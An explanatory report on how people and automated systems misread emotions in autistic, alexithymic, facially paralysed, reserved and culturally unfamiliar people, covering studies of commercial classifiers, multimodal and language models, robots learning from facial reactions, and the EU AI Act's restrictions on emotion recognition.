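Brewer and colleagues cite estimates that about half of autistic people have severe alexithymia, compared with roughly 13 per cent of the general population. Geoffrey Bird and Richard Cook proposed in 2013 that alexithymia, not autism itself, causes many of the emotional difficulties associated with autism. If this is true of facial expressions, a non-autistic person with alexithymia should be harder to read than an autistic person without it.

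Researchers separate the effects of autism and alexithymia in two ways. They can choose autistic and non-autistic participants with similar levels of alexithymia and see whether the groups still differ. Or they can measure autistic traits and alexithymia in everyone and estimate the effect of each while holding the other constant.

Trevisan, Bowering and Birmingham (2016), in *Alexithymia, but not autism spectrum disorder, may be related to the production*, showed emotional videos to children and measured their expressions with software. Alexithymic traits were related to how much expression the children showed, while autistic traits were not. But the study included only 17 autistic children and 17 others, according to *New Technologies as Promising Tools for Assessing Facial Emotion Expressions Impairments*, so it could easily have missed a modest effect of autism.

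Keating and colleagues found that autism was associated with the different use of the eyebrows and mouth, even after they accounted for alexithymia. People with more alexithymia, autistic or not, made angry and happy faces that were less distinct from each other. When they posed emotions while speaking, their angry faces included more of a smile and their happy faces more of a frown. This is a particular problem for inverse appraisal, because observers use smiles and frowns to tell whether an event was welcome.

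Autism and alexithymia are hard to separate completely because they so often occur together. The autistic participants in Keating and colleagues' study scored about one and a half standard deviations higher on alexithymia than the others. Brewer and colleagues found a correlation of 0.67 between autistic traits and alexithymia, and concluded that they could not tell which accounted for their results. Choosing groups with equal alexithymia avoids this overlap, but the autistic people in such a study may be unusually good at identifying their feelings, or the non-autistic people unusually bad at it. Alexithymia is also usually measured with a questionnaire on which people rate how well they know their own feelings, and people with poor insight may not be able to judge this.

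Bird and Cook's hypothesis therefore doesn't fully explain facial expressions in autism. Alexithymia may explain why some autistic people's expressions are sparse or ambiguous, but it doesn't seem to explain why their faces move in a different pattern.

### What camouflaging questionnaires measure

An autistic person may also copy expressions from other people. The most widely used measure of this behaviour is the Camouflaging Autistic Traits Questionnaire, which Laura Hull and colleagues published in 2019. Respondents rate 25 statements about themselves from 1 to 7. Some statements concern compensation, such as copying other people's facial expressions, and some concern forcing oneself to join in. Others concern monitoring one's own face and body to make a good impression. The questionnaire calls this "masking", by which it means hiding autistic traits rather than covering one emotion with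 another.

The questionnaire measures how much effort people say they make, not whether it works. Someone who tries hard to hide their autism and fails can score as highly as someone whose colleagues don't know he is autistic. It is also unclear how much the scores reflect anything specific to autism, because socially anxious people watch their own behaviour closely too, and nearly everyone sometimes tries to make a good impression. The psychiatrist Eric Fombonne raised doubts of this kind in *Camouflage and autism* (2020).

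In 2017, Meng-Chuan Lai and colleagues compared autistic people's traits and abilities, as measured by questionnaires and tests, with how autistic they seemed to a trained assessor, and treated the gap as camouflaging. This method measures the result of camouflaging rather than the effort put into it. But a gap could also arise because a person behaves conventionally without trying, or because one of the measures is inaccurate.

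An observer cannot use either method to determine whether a particular smile is sincere. A man with a high score may have copied his smile from a colleague and use it only when he is pleased, in which case camouflaging has made him easier to read. Or he may smile whenever people seem to expect it. He may also have learned to stop himself flapping his hands when he is excited, which removes a sign that his family could have recognised.

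The 2025 study *A cross-cultural examination of bi-directional mentalising in autistic and non-autistic adults* links camouflaging to stigma, anxiety, depression and suicidality. Observers who react badly to unusual expressions thus give people a reason to replace those expressions with familiar but less informative ones.

### Parkinson's disease and facial paralysis

People who cannot move their faces normally may show little emotion without choosing to. Parkinson's disease, a progressive brain disease, makes movements slower and smaller, including those of the face. Clinicians call the effect on the face "facial masking", although it does not involve concealment. Someone who has it may look bored or stern while enjoying a conversation.

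In *Culture, gender and health care stigma* (2011), Linda Tickle-Degnen, Leslie Zebrowitz and Hui-ing Ma tested how health practitioners respond to facial masking. They showed 284 practitioners in the United States and Taiwan short clips of interviews with 24 patients, half of whom had moderate masking. In both countries, practitioners judged these patients to be more depressed, less sociable and less mentally competent than the patients whose faces moved almost normally. The American practitioners were more biased than the Taiwanese in judging sociability, possibly because Americans expect livelier faces and so read more into a still one.

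People with Moebius syndrome, a rare condition, are born with weak or paralysed facial muscles, usually on both sides, and many have never been able to smile. Other people develop facial palsy later, often on one side only, so their smile can raise just one corner of the mouth and look like a sneer.

People with facial paralysis can show what they feel through their voices, gestures and words. For a 2012 paper, Kathleen Bogart, Linda Tickle-Degnen and Nalini Ambady filmed 27 of them describing happy and sad events. Those paralysed from birth used their voices, gestures and words more expressively than those paralysed later, presumably because they had had longer to learn. In *Communicating Without the Face* (2014), observers formed worse impressions of people with severe paralysis, but better ones of people who compensated in this way.

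Some other people whom observers misread are less able to use this strategy. Parkinson's disease often makes the voice quiet and flat and reduces gestures. According to *Vocal smile is recognized but not embodied in autistic adults*, researchers often describe autistic people's tone of voice as monotonous or exaggerated, so an observer who relies on the voice instead of the face may still misread them.

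### Knowing the condition and knowing the person

In *Looking Beyond the Face* (2015), Bogart and Tickle-Degnen taught some students about facial paralysis and told them to attend to the body and voice instead of the face. These students then showed less bias than untrained students when judging the extraversion of people with facial paralysis, but they were no better at telling which of those people were more extraverted. Adding feedback on the students' answers made no significant difference.

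The dinner host could make the same partial improvement. Suppose three of her guests have Moebius syndrome, and she at first takes their blank faces to mean that each has only a 10 per cent chance of liking the dish. When she learns about the condition, she disregards their faces and returns to her original estimate of 50 per cent for each. This removes her bias, but she still can't tell which of them like the dish. To find out, she has to know how each one shows pleasure. If one guest speaks more loudly 80 per cent of the time when he likes a dish and 20 per cent of the time when he doesn't, hearing him do so would raise her estimate for him to 80 per cent.

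One fact about a person with a paralysed face corrects most of the error in reading it. A diagnosis of autism is less useful, because it doesn't tell the observer which movements a particular person makes when he is pleased. *Participants Over-Estimate How Helpful They Are in a Two-Player Game Scenario* reports that people often judge autistic people more kindly once they know the diagnosis, but still rate them below non-autistic people whom researchers have falsely labelled autistic. More information about the event may not be enough either. When Alkhaldi and colleagues told observers exactly how the experimenter had greeted each person, they still rated the autistic people less favourably. An observer has to learn a person's unusual or weak pattern of expression by seeing how he reacts to things he is known to like and dislike.

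Context helps more in correcting for camouflaging than for alexithymia, because camouflaging depends on who is present. A man who smiles at every suggestion in a meeting may show more of what he thinks to a friend who doesn't mind what expression he has. But a change of company will not help someone with alexithymia who doesn't know what she feels. A friend who wants to know whether she enjoys their weekly walks would do better to ask whether she wants to go again, or to notice whether she suggests the next one.

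## Whether automated systems misread reserved, masking and culturally unfamiliar people

Software that reads emotions usually judges a person by a rule that developers derived from thousands of strangers, whereas a friend can learn over time how that particular person shows pleasure. If her face doesn't follow the rule, the software will keep misreading her however long it watches. Whether real systems make this mistake depends partly on how they infer what someone wants from a picture of their face, and partly on who labelled the examples they were trained on.

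### From pixels to a preference

*A performance comparison of eight commercially available automatic classifiers* (Dupré, Krumhuber and colleagues, 2020) describes three steps that facial systems generally follow. The software finds and tracks a face, then locates landmarks such as the corners of the mouth and measures how they move. Finally, it matches the pattern to a label, usually one of the six emotions in basic emotion theory, and gives each label a score. Speech systems do much the same with features such as pitch and loudness. A language model can name an emotion from a written account, and a multimodal model can use pictures and text together.

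None of this identifies a preference. To infer one, someone has to add a rule, such as that a customer who scores as happy likes the product. Such a rule ignores what the customer is reacting to, which inverse appraisal depends on, and she may be smiling at a message from her sister.

The labels in the training examples come from several sources. Some developers use posed faces. In one well-known database, 78 people acted out the six emotions on request, so each label records the emotion they were asked to show, not what they felt. Other developers use observers' guesses. For RAF-DB, a widely used collection of almost 30,000 images from the internet, 40 people labeled the emotions. Researchers can also ask people what they felt, which comes closest to the inner state but has all the problems of self-report.

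Databases of spontaneous expressions don't necessarily have better labels. In a second database that Dupré and colleagues used, students watched a ten-minute video meant to arouse various emotions. The database's creators then selected expressive moments and labeled the emotions themselves. If a student smiled to cover her disgust, the creators may well have labeled the clip as happiness.

A system trained on observers' guesses learns their errors too. In Brewer and colleagues' study, non-autistic observers missed happiness in autistic people's posed expressions more often than in other people's. Software that copied those observers exactly would get full marks on any test that used their answers as the key, but it would miss happiness in the same faces. Taking a majority vote among many annotators removes errors that vary from one annotator to the next, but not the errors they share.

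### What counts as systematic misjudgement

Every system makes errors, and many of them are harmless in the long run. Suppose a system repeatedly estimates how much someone wants something. Its average estimate is then:

average estimate = w + b + noise

Here w is how much the person really wants it and b is the system's bias for that person. If the errors in separate readings are independent, averaging the readings divides the noise by the square root of their number, so a hundred readings leave a tenth as much noise as one. Averaging doesn't reduce the bias. If b were the same for everyone, the system would still rank people correctly. Critics of emotion-reading systems argue that b differs between individuals or groups, so that a reserved person seems to want something less than an expressive person who wants it just as much.

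To prove that automated systems misread reserved, masking or culturally unfamiliar people, researchers would have to know people's inner states from something other than their displays. They would have to compare groups who faced the same events, wanted the same things equally strongly and were filmed with the same camera. They would also have to report each kind of error for each group, because overall accuracy can hide differences between groups. Suppose software misses 30 per cent of the things reserved people like and mistakes 30 per cent of polite people's dislikes for likes. If it makes no other errors and each group likes half of what it sees, the software is 85 per cent accurate for both groups, even though it undercounts reserved people's likes and overcounts polite people's.

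### The early tests of commercial software

Dupré and colleagues ran 937 videos, about half posed and half spontaneous, through eight commercial classifiers and showed them to 14 people. The people did better overall than the classifiers, whose accuracy ranged from 48 to 62 per cent. The best two classifiers came close to the human observers on posed faces, but accuracy was consistently lower on spontaneous ones. For the spontaneous videos, accuracy measured only how often the software agreed with the database's creators. The set included only three videos of anger and 13 of fear, so it is a poor test of how well software recognises either.

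The same paper cites an earlier experiment more relevant to reserved people. A program called CERT correctly classified 89 per cent of intense, stereotypical expressions but only 21 per cent of subtle ones, while human observers' accuracy fell only from 88 to 79 per cent. *Human Observers and Automated Assessment of Dynamic Emotional Facial Expressions* similarly found that a classifier's scores rose steadily as a face moved from neutral to a full expression. Software of this kind will give a faint smile a lower happiness score than a broad one, even if both people are equally pleased. These experiments did not compare reserved people with expressive ones, so they make it likely that software underrates how strongly reserved people feel, but they don't show by how much.

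The best-known evidence of group differences concerns race. Rhue (2018) ran photographs of professional basketball players through two commercial systems in *Racial Influence on Automated Perceptions of Emotions*. She reports in The Conversation's *Emotion reading tech fails the racial bias test* that, on average, Face++ rated black players' faces as twice as angry as white players', and Microsoft's system rated them as three times as contemptuous. Both systems still gave black players worse scores than white players who smiled as much.

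Nobody recorded what the players felt, so the study found unequal scores, not necessarily unequal errors. But the scores could be accurate only if black players really were angrier or more contemptuous than white players with the same smile, which is hard to believe of team photographs. In Microsoft's system, the gap appeared when expressions were ambiguous and disappeared as smiles widened. If that pattern holds more generally, the bias will affect reserved people most, because their expressions are ambiguous more often.

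These results describe products as they stood in 2018 and 2020, and one of the eight that Dupré and colleagues tested had already gone off the market. *Opportunities and Challenges for Using Automatic Human Affect Analysis in Consumer Research* criticized the lack of validation across such classifiers, so buyers had little basis for choosing between them.

*Auditing Facial Emotion Recognition Datasets for Posed Expressions and Racial Bias* (2025) notes that Rhue used a small set of pictures and only two racial categories. It tested two newer models on FairFace, a large collection with labels for more races. Those labels record how observers perceived a person's race, not what the person felt, so this kind of audit can show that a model calls one group angry more often, but not how often the model is wrong.

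Comparisons between cultures are harder to interpret. *Modeling Cultural Bias in Facial Expression Recognition with Adaptive Agents* (Freire-Obregón, Santana and colleagues, 2025) trained simulated observers on posed faces from either a Western or a Japanese collection. Those trained on clear pictures scored about 0.70 on the Western faces and 0.58 on the Japanese ones, where 1 is perfect. But the observers who judged Japanese faces had also trained on Japanese faces, so unfamiliarity can't explain their lower score. The collections differ in lighting and resolution, as the researchers acknowledge, and the Japanese one shows only ten people, all women.

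### Frightened passengers with neutral faces

A more recent study, *Facial Emotion Recognition does not detect feeling unsafe in automated driving* (van Elburg, Gkentsidis and colleagues, 2025), did record what people felt. It put 32 people in a moving simulator of a self-driving car. In the most alarming of four versions, the car took a bend briskly and braked hard for a pedestrian. Participants turned a knob throughout to show how comfortable they were, from 0 to 10, while a camera filmed their faces.

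Passengers reported clear discomfort using the knob, but their faces mostly didn't show it. Of the 24 people whose faces the researchers analysed, 15 scored as neutral throughout. Eight of the other nine mainly looked happy, typically after the pedestrian had crossed, which may have been relief. Only four showed surprise. Fear made up 0.19 per cent of the total emotion scores, less than any other emotion. A car that treated smiles as approval would have misread these passengers as enjoying hard braking in front of pedestrians.

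The researchers compared the footage with the software's output and found that the software had not missed any visible reactions. The main problem was therefore that participants' faces did not show what they felt, which more accurate labelling of faces would not have fixed. The setting may explain some of the stillness, since everyone knew that the danger was simulated and some participants wore large eye-tracking glasses. However, van Elburg and colleagues cite two earlier studies of automated driving in which software also never detected fear.

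The study doesn't show whether the 15 neutral faces belonged to people who are generally reserved, because nobody measured their expressivity. It also excluded eight participants, some because their ratings were inconsistent and others because the software couldn't reliably read their faces due to glasses, a lowered head or skin tone. Excluding those faces is reasonable in a study of whether expressions reveal discomfort, but in a test of fairness it would hide some of the errors the test is meant to find.

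### Multimodal models and masked emotions

Newer models can take the situation into account, which should help them recognise masking. Li and colleagues tested this with 646 clips from films and other social scenes, including the one in which a shop employee stays friendly towards a thief. They asked models what a character felt, how the character managed the display, what had caused the emotion and what it led to.

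The models often mistook the displayed emotion for the felt one. GPT-5 correctly described the felt emotion in half of the 58 clips where the two differed, and Qwen3-VL, a smaller model, did so in 40 per cent of 55 such clips. When the researchers added notes on what the events meant to each character, such as a threat to the employee's job, the figures rose to 60 and 51 per cent, or about six more clips for each model. With the notes, Qwen3-VL mistook the display for the feeling in only 2 per cent of clips, but it made other errors or left the feeling out in 47 per cent.

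The models also reported masking where there was none. In another task, Li and colleagues told them what a character felt and asked whether the character was altering the display. Three systems, including GPT-5, answered yes in 76 to 96 per cent of the cases where the correct answer was no, most often answering that the character was holding the emotion back. A system that overlooks masking will treat a reserved person's still face as indifference. Reporting masking too often could matter as much to her, because the system may then treat her real indifference as hidden anger.

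Two human participants did much better than the models. On the same 250 questions, they averaged 79 out of 100 and GPT-5 averaged 59. But GPT-5 had only eight still frames and the subtitles for each clip, so it couldn't detect a strained voice and would have missed most brief expressions.

The answer key is also uncertain. A model drafted descriptions of what each character felt, and human annotators corrected them from the video. Many of the characters were fictional, and nobody could ask any of them what they felt. The scores therefore measure how well models agree with attentive viewers about masking. Attentive viewers of the scenes from the game show Golden Balls were badly wrong about players who had both tried to steal.

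### Language models and unfamiliar cultures

The evidence that comes closest to meeting the standard for systematic error uses written accounts rather than faces. In *Dual Perspectives in Emotion Attribution*, Turdubaeva and Lee (2026) gave six language models 5,250 short accounts of emotional events, which students in 15 countries had written for an earlier survey. The survey recorded whether each event had made the student feel joy, fear, anger, sadness, disgust, shame or guilt, and there were 50 accounts of each emotion from each country. The models had to name the emotion while playing the part of someone from one of the 15 countries.

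Accuracy depended much more on where the writer came from than on the nationality assigned to the model. Every model was least accurate on accounts from China and Zambia, with average accuracy on these falling to 62 per cent for GPT-4o and as low as 46 per cent for Mistral. A Chinese persona raised GPT-4o's accuracy on Chinese accounts to 67 per cent, but with an Austrian persona it reached 81 per cent on Austrian accounts. Mistral was slightly more accurate on Chinese accounts with a Brazilian persona than with a Chinese one.

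The models' error, measured against what people said they felt, differs by group, but the cause is less clear. The models did well on accounts from Malawi, which borders Zambia, so a simple bias towards the West doesn't explain the pattern. The accounts were decades-old English translations. Students in some countries may have written less, or translators may have lost more of what they wrote. Having people from several countries read the same accounts would help show whether the errors come from the models or the texts.

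The errors also matter less for inferring desires than you might expect from the percentages. The models mostly confused guilt with shame and anger with disgust, or called other unpleasant emotions sadness. If a model mistakes a Zambian student's shame for sadness, we can still tell from its answer that the event was unwelcome. The models recognised joy very well, scoring above 0.93 out of 1 on a measure that combines the share of joyful accounts they found with the share of their "joy" labels that were correct.

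Models may also misjudge how strongly people in a culture express emotions. *Expressing Social Emotions* (Bhattacharyya, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with 598 European American and Latin American participants from an earlier study, who had rated how strongly they would express various emotions in everyday situations. Latin Americans gave higher ratings to emotions that connect people, such as friendliness, than to emotions that set a person apart, such as pride. European Americans did the reverse. When asked to answer as a member of each group, every model gave the Latin American pattern for both.

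Latin Americans were also the more expressive group overall. Two of the models reproduced this, one showed no difference, and three portrayed European Americans as more expressive. The models' answers varied far less than people's did, and raising the setting that makes their output more random had little effect. The study shows that the models' assumptions about expressivity can be wrong even for a group that appears often in their training data, but it doesn't show that they would misjudge real people's feelings, because they were only playing characters.

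### How far the evidence goes

| Study | How researchers knew the inner state | What they compared |
|---|---|---|
| Dupré and colleagues | Instructions to pose, or database creators' judgement | Posed and spontaneous faces |
| Rhue | They didn't | Scores of black and white players with similar smiles |
| van Elburg and colleagues | Self-report | Faces and reported discomfort, without groups |
| Li and colleagues | Annotators' judgement | Models' answers and annotators' answers |
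| Turdubaeva and Lee | Self-report | Error rates for writers from 15 countries |
| Bhattacharyya and colleagues | Self-report of how strongly people express emotions | Models' answers and two cultural groups' answers |

No study in the table directly tests whether automated systems misread reserved people. That would require error rates for reserved and expressive people who wanted the same thing equally strongly. The studies also don't compare autistic with non-autistic users. Keating and colleagues' finding that autistic people pose emotions differently gives reason to predict more software errors for them, but it doesn't measure those errors.

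There is good evidence that multimodal models often confuse a masked display with what viewers think the character feels. The clearest differences between cultural groups come from written accounts. The warning that automated systems may misread reserved, masking and culturally unfamiliar people is therefore well supported, but these studies don't show how large the error is for any particular group, or that any product is free of it.

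### Robots that learn from a face

Misreading a face matters more when a system uses faces to decide what to do next. In *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020) present a way for robots to learn a task from the reactions of people who are watching but not trying to teach. They describe an earlier project in which an agent favoured actions that seemed likely to make people smile. EMPATHIC instead learns how each pattern of movement relates to how well the task is going.

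Seventeen people each sat alone and watched a simulated taxi move around a grid. It earned 6 points for picking up a passenger, lost 1 for hitting a roadblock and lost 5 for hitting a parked car. The researchers paid each person in proportion to the taxi's earnings, so they had good reason to think everyone wanted it to succeed. They told participants only that they were recording reactions for research.

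Software extracted head movements and facial action units from the recordings. A neural network then learned to predict the points from the reactions, without data on what the taxi had done. Cui and colleagues intended the same network to later interpret reactions to a different task that had no defined points. They report that it could rank the three kinds of event from recorded reactions, improve the taxi's behaviour using live ones, and help to evaluate a robot arm sorting cans for recycling.

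The signal was faint. Six of the researchers watched the participants' faces alongside a disguised version of the game and tried to rank the three objects by value. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect, they averaged 0.21, which means they put about 60 per cent of pairs in the right order. The best scored 0.57, or about 78 per cent of pairs, and was the only one who reliably beat chance.

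Paying participants gives researchers better labels than asking observers, because researchers know in advance which outcome participants are paid to want. It could also provide the missing test of whether the network misreads reserved users. Researchers could measure participants' expressivity, pay them all by the same rule, and compare how often the network misjudged reserved and expressive participants. To study masking, they could seat the robot's designer beside half of the participants. Payment still wouldn't control everything people want, since some may laugh at a crash that costs them money.

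A robot that learns preferences by counting smiles would learn more slowly from a reserved user. Suppose it tries two ways of folding laundry. An expressive user smiles 60 per cent of the time at the method she prefers and 20 per cent of the time at the other, while a reserved user smiles 15 and 5 per cent of the time. To have a 90 per cent chance of identifying the user's favourite, the robot would need to try each method about five times with the expressive user and about thirty times with the reserved one.

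If the two share the robot and disagree, it will fold everything the expressive user's way, even if the reserved user cares more. In every hundred tries with each user, her favourite gets 60 smiles from her and 5 from him, a total of 65, while his gets 20 from her and 15 from him, a total of 35. A network trained on expressive people might learn nothing useful from him, because his still face after a mistake would look like the faces in its training data from moments when nothing had happened. A user who smiles politely at mistakes would do more damage, because he would teach the robot to repeat them.

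### What each remedy needs

Developers could try to correct these errors in several ways:

| Remedy | What it needs | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Individual baseline | The person's reactions to things she is known to like and dislike | Her reactions change with mood or repetition |
| Modelling the audience | A record of who is present and what she thinks they want | She is reacting to the camera, or to someone she imagines |
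| Group adjustment | Measured expressivity for the right group in the right setting | She is unlike her group's average |
| Combining reactions with choices | Real alternatives that cost her something | She has no alternative, or chooses to please someone |
| Abstaining | A confidence score that falls when the system is likely to be wrong | A still face looks like clear evidence of indifference |
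| Asking | Someone able and willing to answer frankly | She is being polite, doesn't know what she feels, or gains from one answer |

Cui and colleagues expect that training a system on particular users would make it more accurate, and might protect people whom the original data represented badly. Van Elburg and colleagues did something similar with skin conductance, rescaling each person's signal separately because the signals of people with low averages would otherwise have almost disappeared. But if someone is indifferent to everything, rescaling will magnify her trivial fluctuations until they look like strong likes and dislikes.

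Using a baseline also means assuming that a person reacts the same way each time. When the nine passengers who had reacted to the alarming ride took it again, only one showed the same reaction as strongly. About half of the others reacted more weakly and the rest not at all, although their comfort ratings had changed much less. A system trained on their faces during the first ride would have classified the second as fine.

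Adjusting for group can make misreadings worse if the developer gets the direction wrong. A developer who took figures from one of the three language models that reversed the order of European and Latin Americans would discount the wrong group's smiles. Even an accurate average would mislead the system about people like Elina, the Finn who smiles at everything she likes.

Information about events and choices avoids some of these problems because it doesn't come from the face. In the driving study, a model given only data on the car's movements predicted comfort to within the allowed margin in 63 per cent of new samples, compared with 56 per cent for a model given only skin conductance and 65 per cent for a model given both. The comparison favours the movement data because the car moved identically in the training and test rides. But a developer who wants comfortable passengers could begin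 by making the car brake more gently, without reading anyone's face.

Abstaining works when the software can detect that its view of a face is poor, for instance because a hand covers the mouth, but it works badly for reserved people. The software in the driving study gave 92 per cent of its total score to "neutral", so a rule to abstain only when confidence was low would seldom have applied. A stricter rule, under which a neutral face counts as no evidence, would have left the system with no evidence about 15 of the 24 passengers. If software abstains more often for people with darker skin, they will benefit less from it, even if it never misjudges them.

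Answering takes a passenger some effort, but the knob recorded discomfort that the camera missed. Still, one participant misunderstood how the knob worked, and the researchers discarded some inconsistent ratings. A car could ask only during the first few rides, to learn how a passenger's ratings relate to its driving, and then whenever it brakes hard and she doesn't look bothered.

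## The EU restrictions on emotion recognition and their scientific rationale

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, entered into force in August 2024. It allows a carmaker to use software that watches customers' faces for discomfort during a ride, if the carmaker follows certain rules. It probably forbids using the same software on employees whom the carmaker has told to try out the ride. Legislators justified the Act's limits on emotion recognition partly by doubts about the science, but those doubts can't explain this difference, because a customer's face is no easier to read than an employee's.

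### What the Act restricts

Article 3(39) defines an emotion recognition system as an AI system for identifying or inferring people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data. These are data that software extracts from someone's body or behaviour, such as her face, voice, gait, heartbeat or typing rhythm. Unlike in EU data protection law, the data need not be enough to identify her. Three rules apply:

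| Provision | Where it applies | What it does | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 5(1)(f) | Workplaces and educational institutions | Bans selling, supplying or using AI to infer emotions, except for medical or safety reasons | 2 February 2025 |
| Article 50(3) | Wherever an organisation lawfully uses such a system | Requires the organisation to inform the people exposed to it | 2 August 2026 |
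| Annex III, point 1(c) | Wherever the ban does not apply | Classes the system as high-risk, which brings duties such as risk management and human oversight | 2 December 2027 |

The last date comes from *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed the high-risk duties but left the definition and the ban unchanged. Systems already on the market by December 2027 will have to meet those duties only if their designs later change significantly. Systems intended for public authorities have until August 2030 to comply. A shop that buys emotion-reading software in November 2027 could therefore use it for years without the high-risk rules applying.

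Fines for breaking the ban can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* notes that authorities have been able to enforce the ban since August 2025, but describes supervision as highly fragmented. The maximum fine for failing to inform people is €15 million or 3 per cent of turnover, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. National market surveillance authorities do most of the enforcement.

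### Smiles, fatigue and written words

In February 2025 the Commission explained the ban through examples in the European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*. The guidelines are not binding, as the German regulator points out in the Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*, so a court could read the Act differently. The main distinctions are:

| Distinction | Outside the ban | Inside the ban |
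|---|---|---|
| Display or emotion | A broadcaster counts its newsreaders' smiles | Software infers from a cashier's frown that she is unhappy |
| Physical state or emotion | Software detects that a pilot is tired | Software detects that an employee is bored |
| Text or biometric data | Software judges an article's tone from its words | Software infers an employee's mood from how she types |
| Customer or employee | A call centre tracks callers' anger | A call centre tracks its staff's anger |
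| Gaze or emotion | Exam software tracks where a student looks | The same software infers that he is anxious |

The first distinction matches the one facial coders draw between writing "6 + 12" and writing "happy". It is scientifically sound, but it leaves employees exposed to display rules enforced by machine. An airline could count its attendants' smiles and pay bonuses for them without inferring any emotion. Under the guidelines, the count falls within the ban only if someone uses it to infer emotions. A manager who sees a low count may well do so, but it would be hard to prove that he bought the software for this purpose.

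Fatigue and pain are harder to separate from emotions scientifically. Software infers tiredness from drooping eyelids much as it infers sadness from a drooping mouth, and people can hide or fake either. Observers in Bartlett's ice-water experiment could barely tell real pain from fake pain. The Commission thinks the ban covers software that infers an intention to deceive. That would include software an employer used to catch staff faking an injury, even though the employer could argue that pain is not an emotion.

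The exclusion of text matters more, because an employer who has a language model judge staff moods from the wording of their emails is not using biometric data, so the ban does not apply. Yet the clearest differences in error between cultural groups come from this kind of system, in Turdubaeva and Lee's test of models on written accounts. If the risk of discrimination is a reason to ban emotion recognition at work, it applies to text as well.

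The European Commission interprets "workplace" and "education" broadly. The ban protects job applicants, volunteers and self-employed people, as well as students applying for admission. A language app that reads emotions is legal if a learner chooses to use it, but a school may not require her to. Emotion-recognition cameras aimed at customers will also capture some staff. The Commission does not apply the ban to these cameras as long as staff are not the target, but the organisation must try to avoid screening employees and make sure that they are not harmed if it happens.

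### Preferences and intentions

The Act does not mention preferences. Recital 18, part of the introductory text explaining the law's purpose, includes satisfaction and amusement among its examples of emotions. The European Commission says companies may not avoid the ban by calling an emotion an attitude, and it considers the ban to cover students' interest and employees' motivation.

Suppose a warehouse robot learns from workers' faces which way of stacking boxes they prefer, much as EMPATHIC learned from people watching a simulated taxi. Its network converts facial movements directly into a score for how much a worker likes a method, without labelling an emotion. Leaving out that label probably wouldn't make the robot legal on the Commission's broad reading, because the score is very close to a score for satisfaction.

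The ban can be read more narrowly, however. In another post in its series, *Red Lines under EU AI Act*, the Future of Privacy Forum points out that the definition in Article 3(39) mentions emotions and intentions, whereas the ban mentions only emotions. It concludes that the ban is narrower than the definition. The two readings differ on software that warns a shop that a cashier is about to steal. The Commission would count this as a banned inference about an intention, and the safety exception would not apply because it covers protecting life and health but not property. On the Forum's reading, the software could be legal if it inferred no emotion.

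The wording supports the Forum's position, while the Commission argues that the rules on emotion recognition should have a consistent scope. If the Forum is right about intentions, a company could try the same argument for preferences. The robot's designer could avoid the question by letting workers choose how to stack the boxes and learning from their choices. These choices are not biometric data, and they are better evidence of what the workers want.

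### The argument in Recital 44

Legislators gave their reasons for the ban in Recital 44. Their argument is roughly this:

1. Emotional expression varies considerably across cultures and situations, and even within one person.
2. Systems that infer emotions are therefore unreliable and may discriminate.
3. They can also intrude on people's rights and freedoms.
4. Employers and schools have power over the people they watch, so these systems could lead to unfair treatment of individuals or whole groups.
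5. The law should therefore ban them at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons.

The first premise is well supported, although its emphasis on culture is questionable. In the Gallup poll on smiling, differences between countries accounted for only about 6 per cent of the variance. Differences between individuals and between audiences make emotional displays harder to interpret than differences between countries do.

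The first premise is not enough to establish the second. If displays vary in ways that software can learn, a system that knows the person, the audience and the event could allow for the variation. The recital's stronger objections are limited reliability, lack of specificity and limited generalisability, which match the criteria that Barrett and colleagues used in their 2019 review. The ban treats all emotions alike, although these problems are more serious for some than for others. Facial expressions correspond fairly closely to amusement but hardly at all to fear.

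The claim about discrimination is cautious enough to be right. Researchers have good reason to expect more errors for some groups, but they have seldom measured those errors against what people felt. One obstacle is that a company has to know which of its test subjects are autistic to find out whether its software misreads autistic people, and EU law gives special protection to data about health. The European Union's 2026 amendments let companies process such data to detect and correct bias if no other data will do and they delete the data afterwards, but companies would still need to find out what their test subjects felt.

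The imbalance of power matters more than the recital suggests. Errors are more harmful because an employee who depends on her manager for a pay rise can't easily refuse to be watched. They are also more likely, because she has a reason to mask her feelings in front of his camera. Friesen's Japanese students smiled more at a surgery film when a man in a white coat joined them, even though he had no control over their pay.

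Even if all the premises are true, a ban doesn't follow automatically. Legislators could have required companies to test their systems and have a person review the results, as the high-risk rules do elsewhere. But review would help little when the face is uninformative, as it was for most passengers in the driving study, because the reviewer would be judging the same footage.

The best argument for restricting emotion recognition software but not managers, who also misread faces every day, is that software can watch every employee all day and repeat the same error about each of them. A manager can at least learn that a particular employee never smiles when she is pleased.

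### If the software improved

The objection to unreliable software would weaken if the software got better, but the objection to intrusion would get stronger. A simple model shows how they combine. Let *a* be the share of readings that are right, *E* the harm that a wrong reading does to the person, and *I* the harm that a right one does by exposing what she feels. Then:

average harm per reading = (1 − *a*)*E* + *aI*

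Greater accuracy reduces the harm only if *E* is larger than *I*. Suppose a wrong reading always does 10 units of harm. The table compares three people whom a correct reading affects differently. Negative numbers indicate a benefit.

| Person | Effect of a right reading | Average harm at 60% accuracy | Average harm at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cashier whose manager learns that she is bored | 4 | 6.4 | 4.6 |
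| Employee whose manager learns that she despises him | 12 | 11.2 | 11.8 |
| Patient whose doctor learns that she is distressed | −5 | 1.0 | −3.5 |

More accurate software would help the cashier and the patient but harm the employee, who smiles at her manager because she would rather keep her opinion to herself. The software would take that choice away. If unreliability were the only reason for the ban, the ban would lose its justification as the technology improved. Intrusion would remain a reason, and it is the better one for singling out employers, who can do most with what they learn.

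### Exceptions for safety and medicine

The model may also explain why legislators exempted medicine and safety, where a correct reading may benefit the person. But the exemption doesn't make the software more accurate. A safety system, for instance, might well look for fear, which seldom shows on people's faces.

An unreliable alarm can still be worthwhile if false alarms do little harm and the system doesn't replace other precautions. The European Commission gives the example of measuring stress or lack of concentration in people who work with dangerous machines or chemicals. If the software wrongly classifies a worker as stressed, she may lose a few minutes. Her employer is not allowed to use the readings for anything else, such as judging her performance. The employer also has to consider whether something less intrusive would work as well. This could rule out many systems, since a guard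 on the machine protects the worker regardless of how she feels.

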